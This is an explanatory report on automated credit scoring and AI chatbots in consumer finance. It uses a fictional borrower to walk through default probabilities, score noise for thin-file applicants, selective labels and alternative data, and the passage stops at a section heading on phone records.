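# Where AI should not make decisions in consumer finance: trust, inclusion and the safety of automated credit and advice

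## Automated decisions in lending, service and advice: the basics

Consumer finance is the business of selling loans, bank accounts, insurance and investments to individuals. Much of it consists of decisions about particular people, such as whether to lend to them, what rate to charge and what to do if they miss a payment. An automated decision is one software makes about a customer without meaningful human judgement on that case. Lenders have made such decisions for decades using fixed rules and statistical scores. Some scoring now also uses machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from past cases. Since late 2022, banks and the public have also had capable chatbots that run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and generate answers.

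We can follow a fictional customer, Denise, who is 27, works in a care home, and wants to borrow £3,000 for a used car. The figures in her case are also fictional.

### A loan application

Denise types her income, rent, employer and address into a lender's website. The lender adds her credit file (a credit bureau's record of her accounts and payments) and perhaps her recent bank transactions. A few seconds later she gets either an offer with an interest rate or a refusal.

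In between, the software first turns her records into numbers, such as the share of her card limit in use or the months since her last missed payment. A model then converts those numbers into a probability of default, an estimate of the chance that she will fail to repay within a set period. In the oldest common method, logistic regression, the model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results into a total z, and computes

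p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If z is −2.2, p is about 10%. The weights come from data on past borrowers whose outcomes the lender already knows. Newer machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with, for instance, hundreds of small branching rules, so the effect of one input can depend on the others, but they still return a probability. A credit score usually carries the same kind of information on a different scale, where more points mean lower risk. A probability of 10% means that about ten of every hundred people with numbers like Denise's default, but the model cannot identify which ten.

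A probability is not yet a decision. For that the lender needs a cut-off, the score or probability of default at which it switches from approving to refusing. Suppose it charges 20% on a one-year loan that Denise repays in one go at the end. (Real loans run on instalments, which complicates the sums but not the logic.) If she repays, the lender earns £600 in interest. If she defaults, it loses, say, £1,800 after collecting what it can. Funding and administration cost £150 either way. Its expected profit is

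(1 − p) × £600 − p × £1,800 − £150.

That is a gain of £210 at a p of 10% and a loss of £150 at 25%. The break-even point is 18.75%, and a lender that only wanted to avoid losing money on average would set its cut-off there. Another might set it at 8% because it has little money to lend or fears a recession. So two lenders with the same model and the same estimate for Denise can give her opposite answers without either making a mistake.

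The lender can also charge riskier borrowers a higher interest rate. On the same assumptions, it breaks even by charging 8.4% to someone with a 5% probability of default, 12.2% at 10%, and 26.7% at 25%. Past some point, though, the lender does better to refuse the loan. A higher rate makes the repayments harder to meet, which raises the probability of default, and it drives away applicants who can borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

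Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance*, a consumer organisation's study of the US market, lists denied credit and higher costs first among the consequences of a bad automated decision. If Denise's true risk of default is 10% and the model puts it at 25%, she goes without the car or pays more than twice the rate her risk justifies. Errors like this are more common when the applicant has a thin file, a credit record with too little history to support a reliable score. If the model underestimates her risk, she may get a loan she cannot repay, which would leave her with debt and a damaged record. The probability of default measures the lender's risk. A separate affordability check calculates whether the repayments would leave her enough to live on.

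### A missed payment

Suppose Denise gets the loan. Six months in, her employer cuts her hours and she misses an instalment. She opens the lender's app and writes that she cannot pay until the 28th.

The chatbot's input is her message and what the lender has connected to it: her account record, the policy on late fees, and a set of standing instructions. Its output is a reply. If the lender also lets it change a due date or set up a payment plan, it is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text.

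Older bank chatbots followed scripts and could not help a customer whose problem was not in the script. Chatbots based on large language models (LLMs) cope with far more varied language, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review that Sheldon Mills led for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers. The review also warns that a model may give a customer incorrect information or misread a policy term. Suppose a lender waives its late fee only for customers who get in touch before the due date, and Denise writes the day after. A chatbot that confuses the two cases will promise her a waiver that she does not get. It may also treat "they cut my hours" as small talk, when a trained member of staff would have recognised hardship and passed her to the arrears team.

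If the lender reports the missed payment to the credit bureau, that will hurt her more than the fee. The missed payment goes into her credit file, and the model uses it the next time she applies for anything.

### A question about investing

Two years later, Denise has paid off the car and has £5,000. She asks a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, how to invest it. Nobody built or authorised the chatbot as a financial adviser.

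Here the input is mostly what she chooses to type. If she leaves out the £1,200 she owes on a credit card at 24%, the chatbot may give a sensible answer about index funds without mentioning that the best use of her money is to clear the card. A good human adviser would have asked about debts before discussing funds, but a chatbot may not. Its answer reads like advice, and she can lose savings by acting on it. She also has less protection if it goes wrong. Mills places these public tools outside the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation from those that do not, and notes that the formal routes to recourse will not apply.

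### Predictive models and language models

The model that scored Denise's application and the models that answered her questions are different kinds of model, though people call both AI.

A scoring model takes a fixed list of inputs and returns one number with one meaning. The same inputs normally give the same number until the lender retrains the model. The lender can also test the model's predictions by counting how many of the borrowers given about a 10% chance of default later defaulted. A model is calibrated if its predicted default rates match the actual ones, and a lender can check this overall or within a group.

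An LLM takes in almost any text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the next fragments, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Consumer Reports describes this as an algorithm guessing "what should come next in a sequence". Further training pushes the model towards replies that people rate as helpful. The LLM doesn't produce a figure that a bank could later compare with a default rate. To test the chatbot, somebody has to decide what counts as a good reply to a question such as "can I pay on the 28th?", word the question in many ways, and grade the answers.

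Two of the weaknesses that Mills lists follow fairly directly from how LLMs work. An LLM's output can be plausible without being correct, and similar questions can get different answers. This inconsistency matters more in a bank than in most places, since a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another. But consistent decisions can still be wrong, as when a scoring model makes the same error about the same group of people thousands of times a day.

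The two kinds also mix in practice. A lender can use an LLM to read payslips and pass the figures to a scoring model. Mills notes that Stripe, Revolut, Visa and Mastercard have all built their own specialised models for financial tasks.

Since President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) in September 2026, US federal bodies have begun to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still say AI. Technologists normally use the term "super intelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but in a US federal text on banking it can refer to an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

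### How much the software does alone

How much harm any of these systems can do depends heavily on what the firm lets it do without human involvement. Mills describes five levels of autonomy, adapting a scale that Feng and colleagues published in 2025. Each level is named for the human's role, and the table lists them from least to most autonomous.

| The human's role | What the AI does | What the human does | Example in the review |
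|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps with a defined task on request | Carries out the task | Staff receive suggested replies during a customer's call |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Shares the work | A customer and a chatbot build a budget step by step |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends | Gives guidance and decides | AI recommends small-business lending decisions; underwriters guide the unusual cases |
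| Approver | Prepares or starts an action | Authorises the key steps | An agent switches savings accounts; the customer authorises each step |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Monitors outcomes | AI resolves service requests from end to end; staff review quality and complaints |

In the third row, "consultant" is the human's title, even though the AI recommends and the human decides. The name makes sense if one pictures the software leading the work and consulting the person along the way. It is easy to misread because in ordinary English a consultant recommends and the client decides, and because a sentence in the review's executive summary beginning "As a consultant, AI compares options" sounds as if the AI holds the title.

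The last two rows correspond to two terms common in banking. An approver is a "human in the loop", who must agree before each action goes ahead. An observer is a "human on the loop", who watches and can step in. Mills is wary of treating either role as a safeguard in itself, since reviewers with too many cases or too little information tend to go along with the machine.

Denise's missed payment could fall almost anywhere on the scale, depending on whether the chatbot drafts a reply for an employee or rearranges her loan itself. Her investment question starts near the top of the table but could move down. For example, Mills cites Robinhood, a US investment platform that lets customers connect their own AI agents to make trades.

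Mills separates automation from autonomy, and points out that when a firm adds AI to a loan assessment that was already automatic, the human role does not change. That is a fair description of the firm, but the important change for the applicant came earlier, when the lender stopped having a person look at cases like hers. A crude scorecard from the 1990s can refuse a loan without human involvement, while a very capable LLM may do nothing riskier than draft letters for someone else to sign.

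### Who uses AI, and who goes without

The best recent figures on AI adoption are British. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth industry survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% use AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The more familiar figure of 75%, which MPs cited in the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), comes from the previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The regulators caution against reading too much into the rise because the survey's respondents and scope changed.

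Both numbers also cover only the kind of firm that answers a central bank's survey. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, which probably explains much of the gap between the surveys.

"Uses AI" covers anything from a coding assistant to a credit model, so the survey's questions about agents are more informative. Of the 105 firms that answered them, 80% have deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make. The figures that DIGIT gives for more independent uses are a good deal lower:

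- 46% have agents that carry out actions within predefined rules.
- 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions, which is roughly the approver stage.
- 16% use agents for automated communication with customers, a share that rises to 34% with planned deployments.
- 2% have agents with broad autonomy.

No more than 9% have or plan agents for sensitive steps such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. These percentages are a poor guide to conventional credit scoring, which can refuse an applicant automatically without an agent.

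The present system serves some people badly. Mills puts the number of unbanked people in the UK at around 900,000 and finds that only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. Denise, with her £5,000, was unlikely to see an adviser.

In the United States the usual measure is the number of adults without a usable credit score. For years the standard figure was 26 million "credit invisible" adults, who have no credit record at all, from a 2015 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) corrects the 2010 figure to 13.5 million, because the original data left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Most of the people removed from the count had a record but no score, so the share of adults with a score rose only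 from 80.7% to 81.6%.

The latest estimates in Kambara show that in December 2020, 7.0 million adults (2.7%) had no credit record, and another 9.8% had one too old or too sparse to score. Together they make up about one adult in eight, or roughly 32 million people. The count is six years old and depends on a single commercial scoring model, and a different model might score some of these people.

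### The disagreement

Some people see those numbers as a case for more automation. Loan officers and advisers are expensive, so firms have tended to reserve them for customers who bring in enough to cover the cost. Mills argues that AI may make it viable to serve people whom firms have found too costly to reach. Supporters also say automated systems should be compared with the human discretion they replace. A branch manager who turned someone down on a hunch left no data for anyone to check, and supporters believe that automated systems with good controls will serve excluded people better. The argument's weak point, which Mills concedes, is that firms may keep the savings, so cheaper decisions may not widen access.

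Others hold that some decisions need a human, however accurate the model is. If a lender is going to refuse someone credit or leave them in arrears, they think a person should hear the case, be able to change the outcome, and answer for it. Consumer Reports makes a related but milder complaint, that AI systems are making "critical, largely unaccountable decisions" faster than anyone can fully explain or validate them. Better explanation and testing could in principle resolve this second complaint.

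Researchers can use approval and default data to settle much of the argument about access, but not the question of what a lender owes to the person it refuses. The demand for human involvement also rests on an assumption they can test, which is that the person involved exercises judgement and does not simply confirm the system's recommendation.

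## Why credit models make more mistakes about people with thin files

A credit score can be biased against a group or noisy for its members. A biased score is wrong in one direction, for example 20 points too low on average for the group. A lender that knows the size of the bias can correct for it by adding 20 points to each member's score. A noisy score may be right on average but much too low for some members and much too high for others. The lender cannot correct these errors in the same way because it does not know whose scores are too low.

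Credit models make more mistakes about people with thin files mostly because a short record is a noisy guide to risk. When someone has a dozen accounts and fifteen years of payments, one missed payment changes the overall evidence very little. If the file holds a single card opened 18 months ago, that missed payment is a large share of the evidence, and it might mean serious money trouble or just a direct debit set up on the wrong account.

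### What noise does to an applicant

Suppose every applicant has a true creditworthiness that the lender cannot see. These values follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 50. The lender sees a score, which is the true value plus a random error. The errors have a standard deviation of 25 points for thick files and 75 for thin ones. They average zero in both groups, so neither group's scores are biased.

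A lender should not take these scores at face value. Outstanding applicants are rare, so a very high score often belongs to a fairly good applicant with a lucky error, and the noisier the scores, the bigger the part luck plays. The best estimate pulls the score back towards the mean:

estimate = 600 + reliability × (score − 600)

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

The reliability is 2,500 / (2,500 + 625), or 0.80, for thick files and 2,500 / (2,500 + 5,625), or 0.31, for thin files. If two applicants both score 700, the one with a thick file therefore gets an estimate of 680 and the one with a thin file gets 631. A lender that approves people whose estimate is at least 640 would refuse the second applicant because their file is thin.

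| | Thick file | Thin file |
|---|---|---|
| Score needed for an estimate of 640 | 650 | 730 |
| Applicants who truly reach 640 | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Applicants approved at a cut-off of 640 | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| Share of the truly qualified who get the loan | 69% | 22% |
| Applicants who truly reach 560 | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| Applicants approved at a cut-off of 560 | 81.4% | 92.5% |
| Share of the truly unqualified who get the loan | 31% | 78% |

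The estimates are calibrated within each group, so applicants with an estimate of 640 have true scores that average 640, whether their files are thin or thick. The lender still turns away 78% of qualified thin-file applicants, because their estimates bunch around 600 and few clear the cut-off.

At a cut-off of 560, the bunching has the opposite effect, and nearly everyone with a thin file gets a loan, including most of those whose actual creditworthiness falls short. Noise therefore leads a choosy lender to turn away good borrowers, and a lender that refuses only the worst risks to lend to people who cannot repay.

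### Measuring the noise in American scores

Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured this in the US mortgage market in *How Costly is Noise?*. They linked TransUnion credit bureau records for 50 million anonymised consumers between 2009 and 2017 with property deeds, lender records and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and combined all minorities into one group. Their low-income group is the bottom quarter of applicants by estimated income. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score.

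Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers checked whether applicants fell 90 days behind on a card, car loan or home-equity line within two years. This is a rough substitute, because among people who did get a mortgage, only 35% of those who fell behind on it were also 90 days behind on another debt. But credit scores are normally designed to predict whether someone will fall 90 days behind on a debt.

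The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.868 for applicants in the top three quarters by income and 0.787 for those in the bottom quarter.

Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the errors came from the scoring formula or from the files. (They call these "modeling bias" and "data bias", but both are sources of noise in the sense used here.) A formula fitted mostly to the majority might predict poorly for other people. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, with up to 219 pieces of credit-file information each. The most accurate model used XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

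| AUC on applicants held back for testing | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial score | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| XGBoost, one model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, a separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, both groups given equal weight | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

XGBoost made more accurate predictions than the commercial score for both minority and non-minority applicants, but it barely narrowed the accuracy gap between them. The improvement is still worth having, because minority applicants got more accurate predictions from XGBoost than non-minority applicants got from the commercial score.

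Separate models made no difference because the same facts predicted default in much the same way in both groups. The groups differed in how many people had informative files. The commercial score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less informative about people with a serious past default. Such differences in credit files accounted for 46% of the minority gap and 53% of the income gap. Laura Blattner told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the data is flawed "for all sorts of historical reasons."

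To estimate how many mortgages applicants lose because of noise, the researchers modelled a lender that combines the credit score with its other information, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. The reliability formula above is the simplest case of this calculation. The researchers also needed to know how risky applicants right at the cut-off were. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, US regulators examine how well banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more freely there in the months before an exam. The extra loans show how well people who would normally just miss out repay.

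They estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants. If the scores were equally precise, the minority approval rate would rise from 37.4% to 45.4%, compared with 54.5% for other applicants. The gap would shrink from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1, so noise accounts for nearly half of it. The rest reflects differences in underlying risk, which the calculation doesn't change.

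The result for low-income applicants is very different, which the paper's abstract obscures by referring to halved disparities for disadvantaged groups. Equal precision would raise low-income approvals by only 0.8 points, leaving a gap of 17 points. Better scores would reveal some good risks whom lenders now refuse, but also bad risks whom they now approve. The low-income estimates are also less certain, because the exams had a less clear effect on lending to that group.

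Another calculation relevant to automation estimates what would happen if lenders had only the credit score to go on. The rate of mistaken refusals would rise from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants and from 9.7% to 14.0% for minority applicants. The other information lenders look at currently provides much of the protection for people with poor files.

### A dispute about better algorithms

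Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from similar data. They combined a neural network with boosted decision trees and used Experian files on a million US households. The model received only the kinds of information that ordinary scores may use. The AUC rose from 0.735 with a commercial score to 0.855 with their model for the poorest fifth of people, and from 0.867 to 0.908 for everyone else. The gap between the groups fell by more than half, and the difference in accuracy between thick and thin files nearly disappeared.

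Albanesi and Vamossy present this as contradicting Blattner and Nelson. The results may differ partly because the two teams studied different people. Blattner and Nelson looked at mortgage applicants, whereas Albanesi and Vamossy looked at everyone with a credit file, including many people who would never apply for a mortgage. In that full sample, their model benefited people in minority areas, ranking them about one percentile higher than the commercial score did. When they narrowed the sample to people with mortgages, the model ranked minority borrowers about one percentile lower than the commercial score did.

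It is unsettled how much a better algorithm narrows the gap, and the answer probably depends on the market. Both teams found that machine learning improves predictions for people with poor files, which is a point in favour of automation, but neither closed the gap.

### When the scores are biased

Scores can also be too generous to groups with lower average scores, given how often they later fall behind on debts, which is perhaps the opposite of what most people would guess. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of White borrowers. For people whose parents were in the bottom fifth by income, the figure was 54%, against 43% for the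 top fifth. The company behind the score had reported no racial bias, using ZIP codes to guess people's race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced it mainly to the guessing.

This does little to help the 39% of Black borrowers with a credit score of 650 who kept up with their payments, because they got the same score and loan terms as the people who did not.

Noise alone can produce such a pattern. Take two groups with thin files as in the example above, one with a true mean of 600 and the other with a true mean of 560. Among people who score 650, the best estimate is 615 in the first group and 588 in the second, because fewer members of the second group have a true score that high and more got there by luck. The scores contain no systematic error, but people with the same score have different average outcomes depending on their group. Blattner and Nelson made this argument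 with simulations after finding a similar pattern in their own data. Correcting for it is awkward because the lender would have to lower people's estimates based on their group, and US scoring models may not use race.

### Lenders never see the loans they refuse

Lenders learn from repayments, which they see only for the people they approved. This gap in the training data is called selective labels, where a "label" is the known outcome of a past case.

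A lender can lack repayment records for most of its applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data published by LendingClub, a US online lender. In 2012, LendingClub received 390,644 applications in this data set and made 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 went bad. There is no repayment outcome for the other 337,277 applicants. Just over half of all applicants had a credit score below 660 or no recorded score, and LendingClub lent to none of them, so a model trained on this data has no repayment records for either group.

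Mistakes then become hard to correct. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a lender uses a model to score applicants, sees outcomes only for those above the cut-off, and trains the next model on those outcomes. If the model underestimates a group's risk, the defaults will show up in the data, but if it overestimates the risk, the lender refuses those applicants and gets no evidence that the model was wrong. The refused applicants also miss the chance to build up a record, so their files stay thin for the next lender. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score "hysteresis", an economist's word for a condition that outlasts its original cause.

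Lenders can also overestimate their models' accuracy when they test them only on approved loans, because the people who got those loans are not typical of the people who will apply (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024, *Fighting Sampling Bias*).

The usual remedy is reject inference, estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. In its simplest form, the lender trains a model on approved borrowers, uses it to label each refused applicant as a likely repayer or defaulter, and retrains it on all applicants. A variant called parcelling sorts refused applicants into score bands and assigns each band a default rate, usually higher than the rate among approved borrowers in the same band.

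The simple version assumes that outcomes are "missing at random". Among applicants with identical recorded details, those the lender refused would have repaid at the same rate as those it approved. In symbols,

P(approved | details, outcome) = P(approved | details).

That is reasonable if the same software made every decision from the recorded details. It fails if staff overrode the software because of information the new model doesn't have, such as a court judgment over an unpaid debt. Parcelling can allow for that, but only if someone correctly guesses how much riskier the refused applicants are.

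*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) shows how badly lenders can go wrong when they guess how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. It revisits a correction that its author helped to publish in 2013, using data from a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. It concludes that the data cannot determine the quantity the method was meant to correct for. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the share of defaulters a model catches, collapses. This can happen because most borrowers repay. At the German bank, a model that predicted no defaults would be correct for about 96% of approved borrowers but catch no defaulters.

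Kozodoi and colleagues could test reject inference properly because they had a sample of micro-loans that a lender had approved at random, which is rare. They found that reject inference had only modest potential to improve a scoring model. A better estimate of how existing models would perform on all applicants, including those refused, helped more. Using that estimate to decide how many people to approve raised profit by about 8%.

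Random approvals are also the most direct way to fill the gap. The lender in Denise's case breaks even at an 18.75% probability of default and loses an average of £150 on a loan at 25%. Suppose it approves 400 applicants at random from those its model puts at 25%. If the model is right, the experiment costs £60,000. But if only 60 of them default, the true rate is probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. At the observed rate of 15%, the lender has been turning away applicants worth an average of about £90 each. The choice has to be random because if staff pick the applicants who look most promising, the lender learns little about the rest.

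Some of the harm falls on the borrowers. If the model was right, about 100 people default on loans they would not otherwise have had, and their credit files get worse. Small loans and a careful affordability check limit this harm, but the lender then learns mainly about small loans to people who passed the check.

Regulation sometimes creates a similar experiment by accident, as the bank exams did. The extra minority borrowers defaulted at a rate of 6.9%, compared with 5.5% for all minority borrowers. For non-minority borrowers, the rates were 6.3% and 4.2%. People just short of the usual cut-off were riskier, but the great majority repaid.

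### When the economy changes

A model learns from how borrowers behaved in the past, so its predictions become less accurate when conditions change. Some delay is unavoidable, because if default means falling behind within two years, a lender has to wait two years to see who did. Albanesi and Vamossy retrained their model every quarter, but its predictions for spring 2008 still came from data for spring 2006, before the financial crisis.

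In a recession, a score can still rank people quite well while its probabilities become badly wrong. The commercial score that Albanesi and Vamossy studied lost only a little of its ranking power, mostly after the 2007–09 crisis. But the default rate at a given score can change a lot, and during the crisis mortgage arrears rose markedly among people with high scores. Suppose a recession doubles everyone's odds of default. The ranking stays the same, but a 10% probability of default becomes 18% and a 12% probability becomes 21%. A lender that breaks even at 18.75% now loses money on the applicants it scored at 12%, whom it still considers safe.

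Drift probably causes larger errors for thin files, because their estimates depend more on the average. In the earlier example, suppose the true mean falls from 600 to 580 and applicants' scores fall with it, but the lender still uses 600 in its formula. It overestimates thick-file applicants by an average of 4 points and thin-file applicants by 14. If the lender responds by tightening its cut-off for everyone, thin-file applicants lose access first.

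### The defaulters a model misses

Some errors are more common for people with higher incomes. In *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (August 2026), Boddupalli trained models on 1,344,936 finished LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2018 and measured recall by income. The main model caught 72.84% of defaulters who earned under $50,000 but only 55.98% of those who earned over $100,000. A chart of predicted against actual default rates showed almost no sign of this difference, because the model was about equally well calibrated in each income band.

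Boddupalli then removed information step by step to see where the gap came from.

| Information the model had | Recall, under $50,000 | Recall, over $100,000 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.84% | 55.98% | 16.86 |
| No income | 68.84% | 61.35% | 7.49 |
| No income or interest rate | 62.78% | 59.23% | 3.55 |

The interest rate mattered because it reflected an earlier judgement about the borrower. High earners who defaulted had paid a median rate of 14.49%, against 15.31% for low earners who defaulted, and the model scored borrowers with lower rates as safer. The rest of the gap came largely from the size of the loan and whether the borrower had a mortgage, which both hint at income.

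Boddupalli treats the gap as a fairness problem, but recall alone does not show who was harmed. If high earners default less often, an accurate model will give most of them low probabilities of default and miss more of the ones who do default. Low earners would be harmed if the model refused people who would have repaid, and the study does not report that rate. The gap also closed mostly because the model got worse at spotting low-income defaulters. Between the first row and the last, recall fell by 10 points for low earners and rose by about 3 for high earners. The data include only loans that LendingClub approved, so the results do not cover the people it refused. They also come from one kind of US loan, with no information on race or sex.

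Data teams often delete past cases that look like recording errors, commonly by checking whether the outcome contradicts a confident prediction. Boddupalli applied such a rule, flagging any default to which a simple model had given less than a 15% probability. The flagged cases were real defaults, and deleting them would have removed 2.40% of high earners' defaults and 0.38% of low earners'. A model trained on the remaining data would have had even less chance to learn that high earners sometimes default.

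### Which errors more data would fix

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, apply the distinction to credit and warn that groups with noisier or incomplete histories are likely to get less certain predictions. A probability of default does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. A figure of 20% may mean that the lender knows the applicant well and that one in five similar people default, or that the lender knows almost nothing about the applicant and has fallen back on the average.

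More information would help in the second case, and some of it accumulates over time. Bakker and colleagues found that scores understated the differences between groups most for people in their early to mid twenties, and captured more of those differences as credit histories grew. Lenders can get some information sooner from new sources such as bank transactions. Outcomes for people whom lenders now refuse would also help, but another million records of approved borrowers would do little to improve predictions for an applicant who resembles none of them.

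Better information will not please every thin-file applicant. A lender that now puts ten applicants at a 20% risk of default might find that seven of them belong at 10% and three at over 40%. The seven would get cheaper loans. The other three would lose theirs and feel refused, even though the decision may spare them a debt they could not repay.

Fuller files would not remove every error. About half of the accuracy gap that Blattner and Nelson measured remained when they compared people with similar files, and it was largest among those who had never defaulted. They suspected that some lenders were not reporting missed payments to the main bureaus, but adding a specialist bureau's records of payday loans (small, expensive, short-term loans) did not change the gap. They found it more plausible that poorer and minority workers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to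 predict.

If so, part of the uncertainty comes from what later happens in people's lives, not from gaps in their files. When Denise applied for her car loan, no record could have shown that her employer would cut her hours six months later. Passing such a case to a loan officer would not remove the uncertainty either because, as Sargeant and colleagues note, the officer can't predict the future any better than the model can.

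## How alternative data widens access to credit, and whom it leaves out

Alternative data is information from outside the credit file that a lender can use to judge an applicant. When Denise applied for her car loan, her credit file might have held a single card, but her bank account recorded every wage and rent payment. Someone with no bank account may still have years of phone records. These sources give a lender more evidence about people with thin files, whose scores are otherwise noisy.

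*Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026) maps 448 firms that use alternative data, based on what the firms publish about themselves. It was written for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. About 82% of the firms mention some form of transaction data, such as bank statements. A third mention mobile money or digital wallets, 20% phone metadata, 12% activity on online platforms, and under 2% social media. The paper does not evaluate how well the firms' models perform.

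### Bank cash flow

A credit file usually leaves out a person's income and savings. A bank account shows whether wages arrive regularly and how close the person comes to running out of money before payday.

Raw transactions need a lot of processing before a model can use them. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the US non-profit FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) first removed transfers between a person's own accounts, which would otherwise count as income. They found these transfers by matching equal amounts that left one account and entered another within three days. Next they looked for payments that recurred weekly, fortnightly or monthly, since regular credits are often wages and regular debits are often rent or debt. From the cleaned records they calculated 1,976 inputs, such as the number of days since the last overdraft. Another input divides the current balance by median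 monthly spending. If Denise has £270 and normally spends £1,350 a month, the ratio is 0.2, or about six days' spending.

Zhao and Cochran tested these inputs on 424,546 Americans who had opened a new credit account in 2018 or early 2019. They compared logistic regression and XGBoost models, each with and without bank data, and simulated a cautious lender that refuses anyone with a probability of default above 3%. Using logistic regression on credit-file data, the lender approved 65.2% of people. Switching to XGBoost added 2.5 percentage points and bank data then added another 0.5, so most of the gain came from the algorithm.

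The averages also hide a split by income.

| Approval rate at a 3% cut-off | Low to moderate income, without and with bank data | Middle to upper income, without and with bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Credit file, logistic regression | 40.3%, 38.5% | 69.9%, 70.8% |
| Credit file, XGBoost | 43.0%, 42.0% | 72.3%, 73.1% |
| Credit score, logistic regression | 41.4%, 38.2% | 69.7%, 71.5% |

Bank data lowered approvals for poorer people in every comparison. It also lowered the share of poorer defaulters who got credit, from 6.7% to 5.6% in the first row, so some people avoided a debt they could not repay. But defaulters were a small minority of the sample, so most of the people who lost an approval must have been people who repaid. By contrast, people with a recent missed payment or similar mark on their file had particularly large and consistent gains in approvals.

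The study is weak evidence about people with thin files, because everyone in it already had a credit score and at least one loan, few had very short records, and none had been refused by every lender they tried. Zhao and Cochran believe the benefit would have been larger with more such people in the sample, but say they cannot be sure. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, two large lenders, supported the work.

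Nam (2023) found a clearer gain in Germany, where an online lender let applicants choose whether to share their bank data. Among otherwise similar-looking applicants, those who shared were more likely to get a loan, paid lower interest and defaulted less. Approvals rose most for people with low credit scores. But because sharing was voluntary, those who shared may have differed in ways the credit data did not capture. *Cash Flow Underwriting with Bank Transaction Data* (2025) also found that bank statements improved every model tested, but its sample was only 611 applicants to one Malaysian business lender.

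People without a bank account don't benefit when lenders use bank data to assess credit. Zhao and Cochran estimate that this data could help lenders score 18 to 40 million American adults who lack a robust credit history. Their range starts from about 50 million adults without a score, a total based on 2010 data. The corrected total is about 32 million, and 6.4% of adults have no bank account. Even if none of those 6.4% had a credit score, about 16 million of the 32 million would still have an account. On the study's more generous assumption that 80% of people without a score have an account, about 26 million would.

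A lender also learns little from an account its owner rarely uses. Zhao and Cochran had to drop 31% of their original sample because the data did not include six months of history from a main current account.

### Rent and utility payments

For many people who have never borrowed, rent is the closest thing to a loan repayment because it is a large fixed sum due on a set date. A lender can count the on-time payments and the months since the last late one. It gets this information from bank statements, or from landlords and utility companies that report to a credit bureau. Experian, a credit bureau, also lets people add utility and phone bills to their own files through a product called Experian Boost.

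The best-known figures come from Turner and colleagues (2012), whom Singhal and ElShazly cite. Adding alternative data moved 64% of people with thin files to a better credit standing and 1% to a worse one. Among people who already had a score, 25% moved to a lower-risk tier and 6% to a higher-risk one. These figures measure only changes in scores, so they don't show whether the people who moved up received loans or repaid them.

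Bill-payment data omits tenants whose flatmate's name is on the account, adults who live with their parents, and households on prepaid meters, which receive no bills. Reporting more payments can also harm people. A tenant who falls a week behind with rent each winter has no mark on her credit file today, but would have several if her landlord reported every payment.

### Phone records

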